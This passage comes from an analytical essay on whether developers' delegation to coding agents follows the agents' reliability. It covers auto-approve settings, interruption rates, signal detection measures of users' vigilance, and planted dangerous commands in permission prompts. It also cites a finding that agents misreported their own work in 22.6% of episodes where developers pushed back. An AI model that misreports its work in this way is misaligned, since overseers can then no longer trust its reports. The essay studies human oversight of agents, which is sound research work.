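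The calculation also assumes that the offer affects later behaviour only by getting people to try the setting in the first week. But someone could ignore the offer, then remember it a month later and turn the setting on. Others might take the offer as a sign that the company considers the agent safe. To reduce the second problem, the company could show both groups the same safety information and vary only how easy it is to turn the setting on. The method also assumes that the offer doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have tried the setting. Finally, the company has to keep counting people who quit, or the two groups will stop being comparable.

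Anthropic may have come close to running such an experiment. When it changed the default to auto mode, it told users who had set a different default that they "may get" a one-time prompt asking if they wanted to switch. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose who saw the prompt. If it chose at random, the logs already contain a randomized encouragement experiment, though only for those users and for auto mode instead of full auto-approve.

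This kind of experiment shows whether early delegation leads to more delegation, but both learning and habit would produce that result. To tell them apart, a company would have to vary the agent's reliability, and few would make their product worse on purpose. Companies do, however, release changes gradually. After the problems in spring, Anthropic promised to roll out gradually any change that might make the model less capable. If it randomly chose which users received each change first, it could compare their approvals with those of users still waiting, and see whether people with 500 sessions react as much as people with 50.

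## Does delegation follow the agent's reliability?

Even if a panel showed that the same people delegate more as they gain experience, and a natural experiment ruled out better models as the cause, learning or complacency could still explain the rise. An analyst could distinguish the two by testing whether delegation follows the agent's reliability, but that requires knowing when the agent was wrong, which is hard to determine from logs.

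### Calibration in log terms

Logs don't record trust, so an analyst has to judge its calibration from the slope and level of delegation. The slope is how much delegation changes when the agent's success rate changes between kinds of task or over time. The level is right if the user delegates about as much as they should, given how much harm the agent's errors would do.

In an invented example, an agent gets 98% of its actions right when writing tests and 80% when moving a database. Two users each split their sessions evenly between the two jobs. The table gives the share of sessions in full auto-approve.

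| User | Tests | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both users around session 50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Learner around session 500 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Complacent user around session 500 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Both averages double, but the learner now delegates 60 points more on the job where the agent is 18 points more reliable, a slope of 3.3. The complacent user's slope is zero. To estimate slopes for many users at once, an analyst can add reliability to the fixed-effects model:

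delegation = user's constant + f(experience) + a × reliability + b × reliability × experience + other effects + error

Here a is a new user's slope, and b is how much the slope changes with experience. Learning predicts that b is positive. Complacency predicts that delegation rises while b is zero or negative.

A slope of zero can be reasonable. If the agent gets 98% right on one job and 99.5% on another, and errors do little harm, it makes sense to delegate both. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in a controlled study. People who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were more likely to delegate, but belief mattered least for questions about images, where most people delegated anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system can perform well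 while merely complying with it, so heavy delegation to a good agent doesn't prove good judgment.

Judging whether users delegate the right amount requires knowing how bad an error is compared with a check, which the log doesn't record. At the learning model's threshold of 95%, where an error is as bad as 20 checks, the learner in the table delegates nearly the right amount. If a bad test were as harmful as 100 checks, the threshold would be 99%, and the same learner would delegate tests far too often.

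People consider the consequences of errors when they delegate. Pochampally and An (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students gave it wide autonomy for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. This makes slopes harder to interpret, because if an agent happens to do worse on risky jobs, a user who delegates based only on risk will seem to be responding to its reliability. Analysts should therefore compare jobs with similar stakes. The students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success, so some users may hold back for reasons unrelated to errors.

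According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), experimenters usually avoid these problems by varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people then rely on it. An analyst working from logs can use only existing differences between tasks and accidental drops in reliability, like those of spring 2026.

### Why more interruptions don't settle it

Anthropic took the rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns to around 9%, as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. But the rate can rise this much even if nobody becomes more watchful. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under full auto-approve, and that neither rate ever changes. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approve then gives

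new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The rates of 1% and 21% are invented, but they are the only constant rates that fit all four of Anthropic's figures exactly. The calculation assumes that turns divide between the two settings in the same proportions as sessions. That assumption may be wrong, because Anthropic counted auto-approve by session and interruptions by turn. If auto-approved sessions had half as many turns as manual ones, only 11% of new users' turns and 25% of experienced users' turns would be auto-approved. The constant rates that fit would then be 1.8% and 30.6%.

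Rejecting a permission prompt also stops the agent, but doesn't count as an interruption. Anthropic reported in its August article on auto mode that users rejected 3% of permission prompts. If each manual turn had three prompts (an invented figure) and users rejected each one independently, about 9% of manual turns would include a rejection. Counting both interruptions and rejections, the share of turns in which users stop the agent would rise only from about 12% to 14% in the example.

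A better test would calculate the interruption rate separately for each approval setting. If the same users interrupted more of their auto-approved turns in their 500th session than in their 50th, a change of setting couldn't explain the increase. Even then, some of the extra interruptions might come from users who wanted to take the next step themselves (7% of interruptions in Anthropic's breakdown) or had changed what they wanted (5%).

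### Stopping the right turns

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how often people react from how well they choose when to react. In a hypothetical example, 10 of an agent's 100 turns contain errors, and two users each interrupt nine turns.

| User | Errors stopped | Sound turns stopped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 80% | 1.1% | 3.1 |
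| Ben | 1 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 10% | 8.9% | 0.1 |

The hit rate is the share of errors that the user stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound turns that they stop. Sensitivity combines the two:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Ana scores 0.84 − (−2.29) = 3.13. Ben scores −1.28 − (−1.35) = 0.07, barely better than interrupting at random. Both have the 9% interruption rate that Anthropic reported for experienced users.

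The theory also measures a person's criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before they react. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance as needing too much evidence for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as needing too little. It warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. A user who stopped every turn would have a perfect hit rate even if they couldn't recognise any errors.

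With few errors, hit rates of 0% or 100% are common, and z is then infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count of stopped turns and one to each total. With this correction, Ana's sensitivity becomes 2.9 and Ben's becomes 0.2. The size of the change shows that ten errors can establish little about one person, so an analyst would have to combine many sessions.

A user's hit rate can also fall without complacency when the agent improves. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless interruption, and a user has a sensitivity of 2. If 10% of turns contain errors, total harm is lowest when the user stops 92% of the errors and 27% of the sound turns. If the agent improves until only 1% of turns contain errors, total harm is lowest when the user stops 58% of the errors and 4% of the sound turns. Even with the lower hit rate, fewer errors get through, about 0.4 per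 100 turns instead of 0.8. The same drop in hit rate would be much better evidence of complacency if the agent's error rate had stayed at 10%.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applied signal detection to people receiving AI advice, counting how often they accepted correct and incorrect advice when their own first decision had differed from the AI's. Agent logs rarely contain a first decision, because most users ask for the work without attempting it themselves. The analyst has to rely on what users stopped or corrected, and needs an independent way to tell whether they were right to do so.

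### Ways of finding the agent's errors

**Tests** are the easiest source, because the agent often runs them during the session and the log can record the result. But they find only the errors that someone thought to test for. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the silent defects passed all the checks provided. Participants handed over 43 of them unfixed and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of those. An analyst who used the same checks would have counted all 43 as successes.

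The analyst should also take results from the recorded test output instead of the agent's summary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes in which developers pushed back.

**Discarded or reverted code** is another possible sign of error. In the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in their commits when it had written nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when they had written some of it themselves. The researchers caution that the higher figure may mean either that the agent's code was better or that users checked it less. Their security scan supports the second explanation. Commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 detectable vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written ones, although the two kinds of session may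 have involved different work.

Merging is not a reliable sign of code quality either, as *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) concluded after examining 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. A revert is better evidence of a problem, but people also revert sound code when plans change.

**Later fixes** can reveal errors that everyone missed at first. Researchers trace a bug-fixing commit back to the commit that introduced the bug. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites evidence that changing only how the standard tracing method compares versions of a file changes its results for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Deciding what counts as a fix is also difficult. In the same paper, labels based on keywords agreed poorly with those of human readers (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Labels from language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about as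 well as two people agree with each other. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) used both human reviewers and a language model to confirm that follow-up changes were fixes.

The statistical method matters as much as the labels. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code to see how soon people changed them, and ran 88 versions of the analysis. For Devin, an agent that works alone, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects found that people modified its code sooner than human code. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three of the 22 did. No version that compared code within projects found a difference. Anyone using later fixes to measure an agent's reliability should therefore report several versions of the result.

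**Success ratings by a model** cover every session, but they depend heavily on the definition of success. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, among users with at least intermediate expertise, about three times as many sessions counted as at least partly successful as met the stricter test of verified success. That test accepted a user's explicit confirmation as hard evidence, so a failed session can count as a verified success if a trusting user overlooks a bug and thanks the agent. Anthropic suspected that managers scored well partly because they were more likely to say when they had got what they wanted. It also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

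Another problem with rating whole sessions is that the agent gets credit for the user's corrections. When a user catches three mistakes and makes the agent fix them, the session ends well and is rated accordingly. The agent will then look most reliable where users supervise it most closely. To avoid this, an analyst has to grade what the agent tried to do before anyone corrected it.

Planted errors solve many of these problems because the experimenter knows where they are. In the study that swapped a dangerous command into a permission prompt, 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked it. But Anthropic didn't publish how often the same testers blocked harmless commands. If they blocked 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their overall sensitivity was about 0.8.

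The share of harmless commands that the testers blocked, which is missing, is also needed to interpret their decline over a session from blocking 17% of the dangerous commands to blocking 5%. If that share stayed at 3%, their sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.2, so they became much worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity stayed at 0.9, and they only became more willing to approve commands.

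These testers knew someone was evaluating them, and they weren't working on their own projects. A company could plant errors in the real work of users who volunteered. It would change only the text of the approval prompt, so approving a planted error would do no harm. Planted errors would have to be rare, because if an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 actions and the experiment adds ten fake ones, users will learn the experiment's error rate instead of the agent's.

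### Errors that nobody noticed

Apart from planted errors, most of these sources depend on someone noticing a problem, and people notice fewer problems when they check less. This can make users look well calibrated when they are not, and the effect grows as they check less under full auto-approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes errors in 10% of turns under both settings, and that users notice 80% of the errors under manual approval and 30% under full auto-approve. The log then records errors in 8% of manual turns and 3% of auto-approved ones. Users appear to delegate where the agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes, even if they chose the setting at random.

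Chat users often show no sign of noticing an error. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that contained a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain, but the figure was still 50% among longer ones. Current models failed much less often on a sample of the same requests, but most of their failures were of the kind that users don't react to.

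*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counted an error only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it missed cases where the developer silently discarded the work or never noticed the problem. The rate of counted errors fell over time, which could mean that agents had improved or that developers were checking less.

*AgentLogs* (2026) gathered 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's servers, including sessions that ended in an error or produced code that nobody merged. Keeping these sessions captures the failures that people noticed and rejected, but not the errors in code they accepted.

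To find unnoticed errors, an analyst could draw random sessions from each setting and have reviewers check them all with equal care, without knowing which setting the user chose. The sample would have to be large. If chance accounted for half the variation in measured reliability between tasks, the estimated slope would be half as steep as the true one, and careful users would seem less responsive to the agent's performance than they are. Unnoticed errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction, so a small audit could replace an overestimate of users' responsiveness with an underestimate.

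### Evidence from repeated use

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used this method to measure how well developers' delegation follows a coding agent's reliability over months of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for research on whether users' trust comes to match an agent's true reliability, and *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites reviews that found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. The closest evidence comes from games and short experiments.

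*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed study, a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams of players chose two agents as teammates for each game, knowing them only by nicknames. The researchers recorded whether teams let an agent act unsupervised and what they did with its suggestions.

In one part of the game, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The team's only control was to mute the agent for the rest of the game, much like turning off full auto-approve. Across 387 such decisions, delegation followed reliability. Teams muted agents less when the agents had recently done well, and up to 30% more on topics where AI struggled. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect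 foresight.

Their timing was worse, with teams muting later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%. The delays don't necessarily show complacency, because the ideal came from a policy that knew every answer in advance. A real team has to see an agent fail before muting it, so even one that reasoned flawlessly would often be late by this standard.

In the other part, a team gave its own answer, saw its two agents' suggestions, and then chose a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt a suggestion. Gor and colleagues defined under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer when an agent had offered the right one, and over-reliance as dropping a right answer when at least one agent was wrong. In the preprint, under-reliance occurred in 3.9% of opportunities and over-reliance in 1.7%. In the version published in July 2026, the rates are 3.7% and 1.5%.

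Both rates are low, but under-reliance rose to 64.5% (60.7% in the published version) when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer. Developers who trust code more when two agents agree could make the same mistake.

Teams also seemed to learn. When their agents disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later on. However, the tournament ended in knockout rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from losing teams dropping out. The players also found out quickly whether answers were right, which users of coding agents often don't.

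In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much that feedback matters. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For some participants it always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the correct assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the incorrect one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants therefore relied more on the correct assistant only when they got feedback, by a margin of 46 percentage points.

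Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the February curve shows trust growing from a cautious start. But accepting a quiz answer is much less risky than letting an agent change files, so beginners may be more careful with agents.

Coding falls between the two conditions, since some errors surface by themselves and others don't. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants who had just seen a visible failure caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When a task without a defect came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but someone learning how reliable the agent is should not forget a failure after one good result. If people behave this way over months of use, their delegation will follow the agent's latest result more closely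 than its success rate.
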